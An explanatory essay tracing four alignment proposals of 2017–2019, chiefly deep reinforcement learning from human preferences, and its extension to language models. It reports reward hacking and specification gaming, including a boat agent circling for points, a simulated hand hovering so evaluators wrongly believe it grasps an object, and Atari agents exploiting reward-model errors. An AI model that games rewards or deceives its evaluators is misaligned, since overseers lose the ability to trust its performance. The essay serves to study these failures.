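# Learning from human preferences, iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling: four alignment proposals of 2017 to 2019 and what became of them

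## Why researchers wanted to train AI on human judgment

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their builders and users intend. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed four ways of doing this, all of which use human judgment as the source of the training signal. Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences trains a system on people's choices between pairs of its behaviors. Under the name RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), it became a standard step in making commercial language models, including those behind ChatGPT. Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate a person who answers hard questions with the help of copies of that model. In debate, two models argue against each other before a judge. Recursive reward modeling uses models trained on simpler tasks to help people evaluate the next model on a harder one. These last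 three had the more ambitious aim of keeping human judgment useful on tasks too hard for people to check. As far as outsiders know, no laboratory routinely uses any of the three to train the models it sells.

### Reinforcement learning and its rewards

Most of this work builds on reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot body. At each step it receives an observation and takes an action, and a number called the reward scores what it did. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into a probability for each possible next action. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. In the notation of the survey *RLHF* (2025), training tries to maximize

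$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

π is the policy, r is the reward for taking action a in situation s at time t, and the expectation averages over the ways events might unfold. The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of an immediate one. Reward in this sense is a signal that changes the network. A trained policy collects a lot of reward in situations like those it met in training, but it does not necessarily pursue reward as a goal.

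The formula doesn't specify where the reward comes from. In a board game or an Atari game, the rules supply it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues observed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that the recent successes of reinforcement learning had come from domains with a well-defined reward. They asked how one would write a reward for a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, and nobody has a formula for recognizing a well-scrambled egg from those. An engineer can write an approximation, but training then produces whatever behavior scores well on it, whether or not the engineer wanted that behavior.

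The usual example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

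The learning algorithm had raised the score, as it was designed to do. Researchers call this reward hacking: gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task as intended. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) thought that treating such failures as badly written rewards to be replaced with better ones missed their common causes. One cause is that agents usually perceive only part of the world, so designers end up rewarding what the sensors report. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can simply close its eyes. Another cause is what economists call Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops tracking success once somebody makes it a target. The amount of bleach a robot uses may be a fair guide to how much cleaning it does, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can earn that reward by pouring it down the drain.

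DeepMind researchers later gathered about 60 cases of this kind. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) noted that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. If they are right, accurate rewards matter more as algorithms improve, and a reward that worked well for one agent may not work for a more capable one.

A person watching the boat would have seen the problem at once. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling, as might training on demonstrations, since most people would try to finish the course. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) described the general approach, in which a system learns what to achieve from a person's feedback and how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. They were optimistic because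 networks can learn to tell cats from dogs from labeled pictures, even though nobody has written down the visual differences. They thought networks might learn a user's intentions in a similar way, but stated this as an assumption.

### Prosaic alignment

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who later co-wrote three of the four papers, argued in November 2016 that known machine-learning methods might be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. This possibility made the problem urgent, because researchers could not assume that AGI would require a new insight into how intelligence works. Christiano called AGI built this way "prosaic AGI", and research on aligning it has been called prosaic alignment since.

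He thought that a prosaic system with superhuman abilities would most likely come from reinforcement learning, because the other known frameworks would need new ideas to surpass human performance. In 2016 a programmer could already write code that might conceivably yield such a system, given enough computing power and a good deal of tuning, but nobody could write even speculative code for a system that would pursue its users' values. The existing approaches to alignment were research projects with no predictable end date.

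To show what could go wrong, Christiano imagined an automated company trained to maximize its profit. While the company is weak, its shareholders and the law can keep it in check, and everyone may benefit from it. A much more powerful version might influence government policy or extort its rivals, and its shareholders could not make it serve any of their interests besides profit. Developers could agree to limit what such systems can do, but anyone who did not fully comply would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors might overtake the rest.

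Christiano argued that researchers did not need to wait until the systems existed, because alignment proposals depended only weakly on details still to come, such as the architecture of the networks. Even if the right approach did depend on an unknown detail, waiting would have limited benefit. Researchers could bet on the most likely possibility now, so knowing the answer in advance would speed up their work by at most one divided by the probability of that possibility. If that probability were one in four, the speedup would be at most fourfold.

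Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%, because over the previous 30 years learning algorithms with large amounts of computation and data had done surprisingly well against approaches that require understanding how to think. That is a modest probability for something he wanted to be the largest focus of alignment research, but he had other reasons too. He expected the lessons to carry over to other kinds of AGI. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work would be worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as it would if AI came later, and an early arrival was more likely to come from known methods. He presented these as the rough heuristics they were. His claim that the missing details hardly mattered was easier to challenge, since his argument considered game-playing agents and did not mention language models. Preference learning did later move from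 video games to text, which supports his claim for that method at least.

Some researchers disagreed with the whole direction. Christiano attributed this disagreement especially to people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. On their view, aligning prosaic AGI is probably infeasible, an aligned system will most likely require a much deeper understanding of intelligence, and humanity is in serious trouble if AGI arrives before that understanding. MIRI's researchers therefore worked on theories of ideal reasoning, such as how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove.

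Christiano had two replies. First, showing that a problem is insoluble means ruling out every possible solution, and he knew of no argument for infeasibility that was nearly that rigorous. Second, if the problem is insoluble, people need to find out early, because coordination among developers would then be the only protection left. The second reply makes the research worth doing whether or not the problem can be solved, although years of failed attempts would not prove it insoluble, and a partial success could hide the fact that it is.

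The disagreement continued after Christiano proposed a specific scheme. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* that he could see no concrete setup in which all the parts of the scheme worked at the same time. Christiano granted that the difficulties were legitimate, but answered that most of them would also affect MIRI's theoretical program, and that doing without large-scale machine learning would be a "very serious handicap". The two sides differed on whether it is acceptable for a safe method to be much weaker than the unsafe alternatives. The researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind assumed that it is not. Leike and colleagues wanted aligned training to cost no more and perform no worse than unaligned training, so that nobody would have a reason to build unaligned systems.

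### Scalable oversight as a problem of cost

Human judgment is slow, and reinforcement learning needs a great deal of feedback. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Christiano co-wrote in June 2016, called this problem "scalable oversight". It arises when a designer has the right objective, or at least a way to evaluate it, but cannot evaluate it often. The paper distinguishes this from accidents where the designer writes down the wrong objective, and from those where the objective is right but the system does harm while learning.

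Amodei and colleagues illustrated the problem with a robot that cleans offices. Its real objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the designer relies on quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy on walking in or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray cellphones, and these signals can miss a phone thrown away by mistake. Asking people whether they have lost anything would be a good check, but the robot can ask only occasionally.

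The paper's main suggestion was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but researchers score it on all of them. To do well, the agent has to learn which easily observed signals predict the reward, and when they stop predicting it. The user's answer to "is the room clean?" may predict the result of a long inspection, and a check for visible dirt may predict the user's answer. Hiding a mess under the rug would make the user's reaction a poor guide to the real reward, so the agent should learn to avoid hiding things. The paper proposed starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes, and then moving on to Atari games.

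Another suggestion was hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a top-level agent makes a few abstract decisions, delegates the details to sub-agents, and rewards them for completing their parts. The simplest idea on the list was to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions wherever the real reward is missing. Christiano and colleagues did much the same a year later using human comparisons as data, and their agents learned from feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment.

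In the 2016 version of the problem, the overseer is able to judge the work but short of time. With a few hours to check, the user could tell whether the office is clean. Researchers later extended the term to tasks that a supervisor cannot evaluate without help, however much time is available, and this is now its usual meaning. Using fewer labels does little to help with such tasks, because the labels themselves would be wrong.

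### A ladder of tasks

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) ordered tasks by what a person can contribute to the training. The first level consists of tasks that people can demonstrate, such as labeling an image or picking up a block with a robotic gripper. A system can learn these by imitation, along with any biases in the examples. The second level consists of tasks that people cannot perform but can judge. For example, anyone can recognize a backflip, even though hardly anyone could work out the joint movements that make an oddly shaped simulated robot do one. The third level consists of tasks where a person cannot judge the result even after seeing it, because the behavior is too complicated to follow or the answer contains a flaw too subtle to notice.

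They compared the two lower rungs to P and NP, two classes of problems in the theory of computation. A computer can solve problems in P quickly, while for problems in NP it can at least check a proposed answer quickly. Leike and colleagues gave the example of a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding one can take a very long time in the worst case, but checking one is easy. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are easier to check than to find.

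Whether the same holds for the tasks people care about is an empirical question. Leike and colleagues listed as the second assumption behind their program that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. They conceded an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer "yes" is about as hard as answering. They proposed asking for an explanation as well, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce. That helps only if the person can spot the flaw in a bad explanation, and it is uncertain whether people can do this for the hardest tasks.

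A task can be beyond human judgment for different reasons. Leike and colleagues mentioned machine code, which is too technical for most people; the internal activations of a neural network, which are too numerous; and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects come late. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) added economic policy and the security of a large computer network. People could judge an economic policy by growth several years later, but a system that waits years for each piece of feedback learns very slowly. Christiano and colleagues also divided the ladder differently, grouping demonstration and judgment as "human" training signals, above an "algorithmic" category for goals that a program can score, such as winning at Go. They knew of no general method for the tasks "beyond human".

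The boundaries between these rungs can move, and an evaluator may cross one without noticing. Krakovna and colleagues described a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the person giving feedback thought it was grasping the object. The task would have been easy to judge from another camera angle. What a person can evaluate therefore depends partly on the view, time and help available, which researchers could try to improve.

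Preference learning relies on human judgment without trying to improve it. Christiano and colleagues presented it in 2017 as a way to train systems on tasks where people can only recognize the desired behavior, and it has no special provision for tasks where they cannot do even that. The proposals of 2018 keep a person in the process and try to help that person with answers to smaller questions (amplification), an opponent who points out flaws (debate) or assistants trained to help with evaluation (recursive reward modeling).

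| Date | Proposal | Authors | Laboratory | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences | Christiano and colleagues | OpenAI and DeepMind | Tasks people can judge but not necessarily demonstrate |
| May 2018 | Debate | Irving and colleagues | OpenAI | Tasks people cannot judge unaided |
| October 2018 | Iterated amplification | Christiano and colleagues | OpenAI | Tasks people cannot judge unaided |
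| November 2018 | Recursive reward modeling | Leike and colleagues | DeepMind | Tasks people cannot judge unaided |

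## Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences (2017)

A reinforcement learning agent can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to score in full. Christiano and colleagues instead trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which behavior a person would prefer. People judged a small sample of the agent's behavior, and the reward model supplied the reward for all of it. Researchers had tried versions of this idea since at least 2009, but on much simpler tasks.

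### Earlier work with human feedback

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presented TAMER, a framework in which a trainer watches an agent and presses one key to approve of what it just did and another to disapprove. A simple model learns to predict these signals, and at each step the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, TAMER does not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assumed that trainers already consider an action's long-term effects when they press a key. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. The other methods had learned almost nothing by then, although the best of them cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game after thousands of games.

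Other researchers asked people for comparisons instead of approval. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) developed *APRIL* with swarms of robots in mind. An expert may be unable to write a reward for a single robot in a swarm, or to demonstrate what it should do, but can often tell which of two attempts went better. The agent shows the expert a complete attempt and asks whether it beats the best one so far. The algorithm scores attempts with a weighted sum of features and fits the weights to the expert's answers. They tested it on two small problems, using a computer program as the expert: getting a car up a hill by rocking it back and forth, and choosing drug doses for simulated cancer patients. After about 15 attempts, it matched a method that starts from an expert's demonstration.

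Complete attempts take a long time to watch. Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli asked an expert to compare pairs of short clips that begin in the same situation, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. One of their methods chose situations where two plausible policies would behave differently. The expert was again a program. In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues added a model of the user's mistakes. They expected people to be unreliable both early and late in training, because the first attempts all look equally bad and the last ones are almost equally good.

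Christiano and colleagues took their basic approach from Akrour's group and their way of asking for feedback from Wilson's. They described their main contribution as scale. Akrour's group had worked on continuous problems with four degrees of freedom, while the 2017 experiments included simulated robots with dozens, and Atari games that the agent had to learn from the screen image. Deep networks replaced weighted sums of features, and people without technical training gave much of the feedback. Short clips let the team collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, in less than ten times as much human time.

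A few months later, another group's *Deep TAMER* (2017) used a deep network to extend TAMER to images. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues pointed out in their 2019 survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, that a Deep TAMER agent had ended up playing better than its human trainers. This supports an assumption behind all of this work, that people can teach a task without being good at it.

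### The training loop

The 2017 method repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software picks pairs of clips from the policy's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person.
3. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equally good, or answers that they cannot be compared. The software discards pairs of the last kind and stores the other answers.
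4. The reward model trains on the stored answers, and its new predictions become the reward in step 1.

These steps run at the same time, so the policy keeps acting and learning while a person is still comparing two clips, and the reward for the same behavior can change during training. Christiano and colleagues therefore preferred policy-gradient algorithms, which directly adjust the probabilities of the policy's actions and had already worked with changing rewards.

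At the start, the policy acted at random, and people compared clips of its behavior. The first 500 comparisons in the Atari experiments and a quarter of all comparisons in the robotics experiments came from this stage. After that, people were asked for comparisons less and less often. The policy needs a reasonable reward model from the beginning, but later comparisons are also necessary because a better policy reaches situations that the random one never did. For example, a Breakout agent that misses every ball provides no clips of a nearly cleared screen.

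The researchers also had to remove other clues about the task. In the standard robotics tasks, an attempt can end when the robot falls over, and an agent can learn from this what to avoid. They took out these early endings, stopped telling the Atari agents when they had lost a life, and covered the score on the screen. They also dropped a penalty for large motor forces from the robotics rewards, because a person watching a clip cannot see forces.

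### How comparisons become rewards

The reward model is a neural network that gives a number, r̂, for each step of the agent's behavior. To train it on comparisons, the researchers needed a formula connecting these numbers to a person's choices. For two clips σ¹ and σ², they used

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

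The left side is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip, and o and a are the observation and action at each step. If the predicted rewards add up to 2 in the first clip and 1 in the second, the probability is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. If the totals were equal, the probability would be 0.5, and it approaches 1 as the first clip's lead grows.

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Totals of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so the comparisons cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Before training the policy on the rewards, the researchers shifted and rescaled them to have an average of zero and a constant spread.

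This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to estimate scores from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other. Researchers later used the Bradley-Terry model to train language models on human preferences.

Training adjusts the network to make the answers that people gave as probable as possible. It does so by minimizing the cross-entropy loss

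$$\text{loss}(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{i} \Big( y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \Big)$$

The sum runs over all stored comparisons. For each one, p is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the first clip, and y is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and 0.5 if they called a tie. In the example, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the person chose the first clip, and about 1.31 if they chose the second. An unexpected answer therefore changes the network more than an expected one. Training on a tie brings the two totals closer together.

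People sometimes press the wrong key or misread a clip, even when one clip is clearly better. The plain formula gives such an answer almost no probability when the totals are far apart. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. In a follow-up study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues made the same assumption and wrote the corrected probability as 0.9P̂ + 0.05. The correction only lowers the example's 0.73 to 0.71, but it matters much more when the totals are far apart. If they differ by 10, a single wrong answer adds 10 to the uncorrected loss. With the correction, no single answer can add more than about 3.

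A person judges a clip as a whole, whereas the reward model has to score each step. The model can learn which moments matter because the same kinds of events recur in thousands of clips. For example, if people usually reject clips in which an enemy hits the player's ship, lowering the predicted reward for those hits reduces the training loss. Learning how much something matters is harder. As Ibarz and colleagues pointed out, a comparison between clips worth 10 and 11 points gets the same label as one between clips worth 10 and 100. The model can learn to distinguish these cases only if it is also trained on comparisons with clips of intermediate value.

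### Choosing which clips to compare

Human answers were scarce, so Christiano and colleagues tried to ask about the most informative pairs. They trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random sample of the stored comparisons, drawn with replacement, and used the average of the models' outputs as the policy's reward. To choose questions, the software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict the person's answer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions differed most.

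Disagreement among the models is a rough sign that they have not yet learned what people think of a situation. In some tasks, the agent learned better when the software picked pairs at random. A pair can also be hard to predict because it is hard to judge, and then the answer teaches the models little. Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing by disagreement was no better than random choice in their Atari games and slowed the updates, so they used a single reward model and random pairs.

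### Robots and Atari games

In most experiments, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a reward. They hid this reward from the agent and used it afterwards to measure the agent's performance. Contractors compared the clips, typically taking three to five seconds per pair, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. For comparison, the researchers trained some agents on answers from a program that always chose the clip with more of the true reward, and others directly on the true reward.

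The first set was eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward or a four-legged one walk. Agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. With 1,400 answers from the program, agents did slightly better on average than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit earlier, for behavior that usually comes before success.

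People clearly beat the program on one task, which used the four-legged Ant robot. The instructions asked contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this guided learning better than the small bonus for staying upright in the original reward. The instructions for the other robots were also specific. For the hopping robot, contractors had to compare how far its center moved to the right and, if two clips were roughly tied, how high it was. Somebody had already defined the goals of these tasks quite precisely, so the results show that comparisons can transmit a known goal, but they are weaker evidence that comparisons can transmit a goal nobody has managed to write down.

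The second set consisted of seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each. Contractors first had to play the game for five minutes. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 answers from the program were enough to match or nearly match training on the true reward. In Seaquest and Qbert, the agents learned more slowly but ended near the same level. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a great deal but did not reach that level. Human answers usually worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse.

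Qbert was the clearest failure. In this game, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colors, and the agent trained with human feedback never learned to beat the first level. The researchers thought short clips of the game might be confusing and hard to judge. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote more bluntly that the method "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout.

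In the racing game Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on human feedback beat the same kind of agent trained on the true score. Points come from passing other cars, and an agent that explores at random rarely passes any. The contractors tended to prefer any progress toward passing a car, which gave the agent something to learn from before it could score.

Each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, while the others average three or five, so small differences between human feedback and the program's feedback could be chance. The broad finding, that a few hours of comparisons can replace a reward function in many tasks, does not depend on any one curve. On two of the robotics tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback because of time constraints.

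### Behavior without a reward function

The researchers then tried three behaviors that had no existing reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them after about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background confused it.

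For the backflip, the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, using a formula that combined the robot's rotation, height and speed. The agent trained with it did flip, but OpenAI judged the result much less elegant than the backflip learned from comparisons. There was no score to measure these behaviors, so the evidence consists of videos. DeepMind's announcement described the backflip as something a non-expert could teach, but according to the paper, the researchers themselves gave the feedback for all three behaviors.

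Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run with 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of labor, or $36 at the US minimum wage. A day on a rented machine with one graphics processor cost about $25. Because the two costs were already similar, they argued that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns. Leike and colleagues wrote that the number of comparisons, several hundred to several thousand per task, would have to fall before the method could be applied to real-world problems. The labor estimate is low because an untrained person could judge each comparison in a few seconds, whereas 5,000 comparisons that each took an expert an hour would take 5,000 hours.

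### When the reward model is wrong

The researchers tested which parts of the method mattered by removing or changing them one at a time, using the program's answers in place of people's. In the robotics tasks, a reward model trained on single frames instead of clips needed many more comparisons to do as well. Training it on numerical scores instead of comparisons made the robotics results much worse, because the size of the rewards varied widely. In Atari, where they had reduced the rewards to little more than plus or minus signs, neither form of feedback was consistently better.

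The most important test varied when the feedback was collected. In one version, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training and none later. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and some agents behaved strangely. In Pong, where a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, an agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

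Leike, Martic and Legg explained how this kind of reward hacking comes about. If the agent keeps exploring without new feedback, it reaches situations that nobody has judged, and the reward model overestimates the value of some of them. Training then steers the policy toward those situations because their predicted reward is highest. Human mistakes cannot explain the Pong rallies, since the program had answered every question according to the true reward. The reward model had learned from correct answers about early play, but its predictions about later play were wrong.

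Ibarz and colleagues, including three of the 2017 authors, studied learning from preferences more closely in nine Atari games. They first trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert player, then improved them using preferences. The recordings helped most in games that are hard to explore, because an agent that wanders at random produces few clips worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress on preferences alone. When agents learned from both recordings and preferences, about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

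In a separate experiment, they froze the reward model from their most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the reward model was fully trained from the start, the new agent did not do significantly better than under the usual procedure in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. During training, the predicted reward rose while the actual game score collapsed. The same reward models had been good enough to train the original agents, but the new agents learned in a different order and found errors that the original agents had not exploited.

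When the reward model kept learning alongside the agent, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary episodes of this kind. Once an agent starts to exploit an error, the exploit appears in the clips, annotators mark it down, and the reward model stops rewarding it. This worked even though feedback was fairly slow. In the runs with human annotators, new labels arrived about every six hours, after roughly 1.2 million steps of play. The researchers concluded that online feedback effectively prevented reward hacking in Atari games. In a game, an annotator can see the exploit within a couple of seconds, and a few hours of bad play harm nobody. The result is less reassuring for tasks where exploits are harder to spot or a few hours of bad behavior could do harm.

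### When the evaluator is wrong

Further comparisons correct the reward model only if the people making them are right. In the 2018 experiments, feedback from people led to better play than feedback from the program in just one game, Beamrider, and to clearly worse play in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Careless mistakes, which annotators made in 5 to 10% of their answers, explain some of this. They had little effect in most games but made play much worse in Montezuma's Revenge.

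Other failures came from sensible-looking preferences. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators marked down clips in which the character died, although the game deducts no points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball because the restart offered an easy hit. Annotators also favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this trapped it in repetitive, fruitless behavior. Encouraging progress in this way had helped in Enduro a year earlier, so people's intuitions about useful steps can speed up learning or misdirect it, depending on the game.

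In the 2017 work, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of an object so that it only appeared to evaluators to be grasping it. This could have happened even if the reward model predicted the evaluators' choices perfectly, and more comparisons from the same view would have rewarded the same behavior again. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for evaluators to estimate how far the hand was from the object.

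## From video clips to language models, 2017 to 2022

Christiano wanted to try preference learning on language models soon after the first experiments with games and robots. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It continues an opening text, called the prompt, by repeatedly picking a likely next token. In mid-2017, Alec Radford of OpenAI helped Christiano build a prototype with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in order. The results did not look promising enough to scale up. OpenAI's later language models, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, use a different design called the transformer, which was not available for the prototype.

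Christiano later said that he had planned to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018 and a first prototype of amplification around the end of that year, and that both plans were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, was even more convinced that language was the most important domain to study. He wanted to start with human feedback and then go beyond it using debate. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models, or train existing models further for a particular purpose. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure because other people at OpenAI were still developing GPT-2.

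Irving's team finished its first project in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team, which published a more polished version of the work in 2020. Some members then began applying the method to OpenAI's products, and this work grew into a separate team under Ryan Lowe. Others started working on tasks where people need help from AI to judge the result, beginning with summaries of whole books. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike took over from him.

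The move to language also served the more ambitious proposals, amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling, because they require people and models to exchange complicated ideas, which people do in natural language. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave this as the safety reason for their work in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They did not think language models were ready for those proposals in full.

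### Rewarding whole answers

The Atari agents of 2017 started out acting at random, whereas a language model is first pretrained on a large collection of text, so it can write fluent sentences before anyone gives it feedback. The usual next step was to fine-tune it on examples written by people, such as articles paired with good summaries. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this training makes the human-written text as probable as possible without distinguishing important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also teaches the model to imitate the bad examples along with the good ones. A reward based on human preferences can penalize the errors that people care about.

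People now compared whole answers instead of short clips, and the reward model gave a single number, r(x, y), to an answer y to a prompt x. The reward model was a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a number, because scoring text requires understanding it. It learned from the comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, much as before. The policy then generated answers, and the PPO (proximal policy optimization) algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

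Without any restriction, this procedure can destroy the fluency that pretraining provided. When Ziegler's team rewarded a model for positive-sounding text and nothing else, it wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!" They prevented this by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, ρ(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the reward for answers that have become more likely during training and slightly raises it for those that have become less likely, but its average over the policy's own answers is never negative. That average is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so researchers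 usually call this the KL penalty.

Suppose the reward model scores an answer 1.5, and the policy is 1,000 times as likely to write it as the starting model was. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. Multiplying this by β = 0.1, which Ziegler's team used for summaries of news articles, gives a penalty of 0.69 and a total reward of 0.81. A second answer that scores only 1.0, but is exactly as likely as it was at the start, has no penalty, so its total reward is higher. With β = 0.03, their value for summaries of Reddit posts, the penalty on the first answer is only 0.21, and its total of 1.29 is the higher one. In an answer of 50 tokens, making each token about 15% more likely is enough to make the whole answer 1,000 times as likely.

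The formula also determines what training would produce if it ran to perfection. The ideal policy is

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. If one answer scores 0.5 more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 150 with β = 0.1, and about 17 million with β = 0.03. Training in the 2019 experiments stopped well short of this ideal, but under the formula the policy can only reweight answers that the starting model might already have written.

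The penalty kept the policy's answers varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model had learned to predict human choices. In some of the 2019 tasks, labelers (the people paid to give feedback) judged only the style of a text, so the team also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### GPT-2 and the copied summaries

Ziegler and colleagues gave a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) two easy tasks and two harder ones. The easy tasks were to continue a book excerpt in a positive mood or with vivid physical description. The harder tasks were to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Labelers from the company Scale AI read each prompt with four possible answers and picked the best. Reading a prompt took time, so the team used four answers to get more than one comparison from it. They had first tried ratings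 from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently and their scores drifted as the model changed.

On the style tasks, labelers preferred the model fine-tuned on 5,000 human choices to the original 88% of the time for positive mood and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement. The team also trained a model on the output of a program that recognizes positive product reviews, and labelers preferred the model trained on human choices to this one in 77% of cases. The program had learned to recognize how satisfied customers write, which is a poor guide to what readers find cheerful in a story.

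Training the model to summarize took 60,000 choices by labelers. They preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news. But the model copied most of its sentences word for word from the source text, 98% of them in news summaries and 71% in Reddit summaries. It usually skipped greetings and other preambles, and Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers". Even so, labelers slightly preferred a trivial method that always copied the first three sentences.

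The one advantage of copying is accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only claims that the source supported. For a model trained on human-written summaries, the figures were 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and mixed up names. Labelers were instructed to penalize inaccuracy, but nothing in the instructions discouraged copying, so training may have reinforced copying as the easiest way to be accurate.

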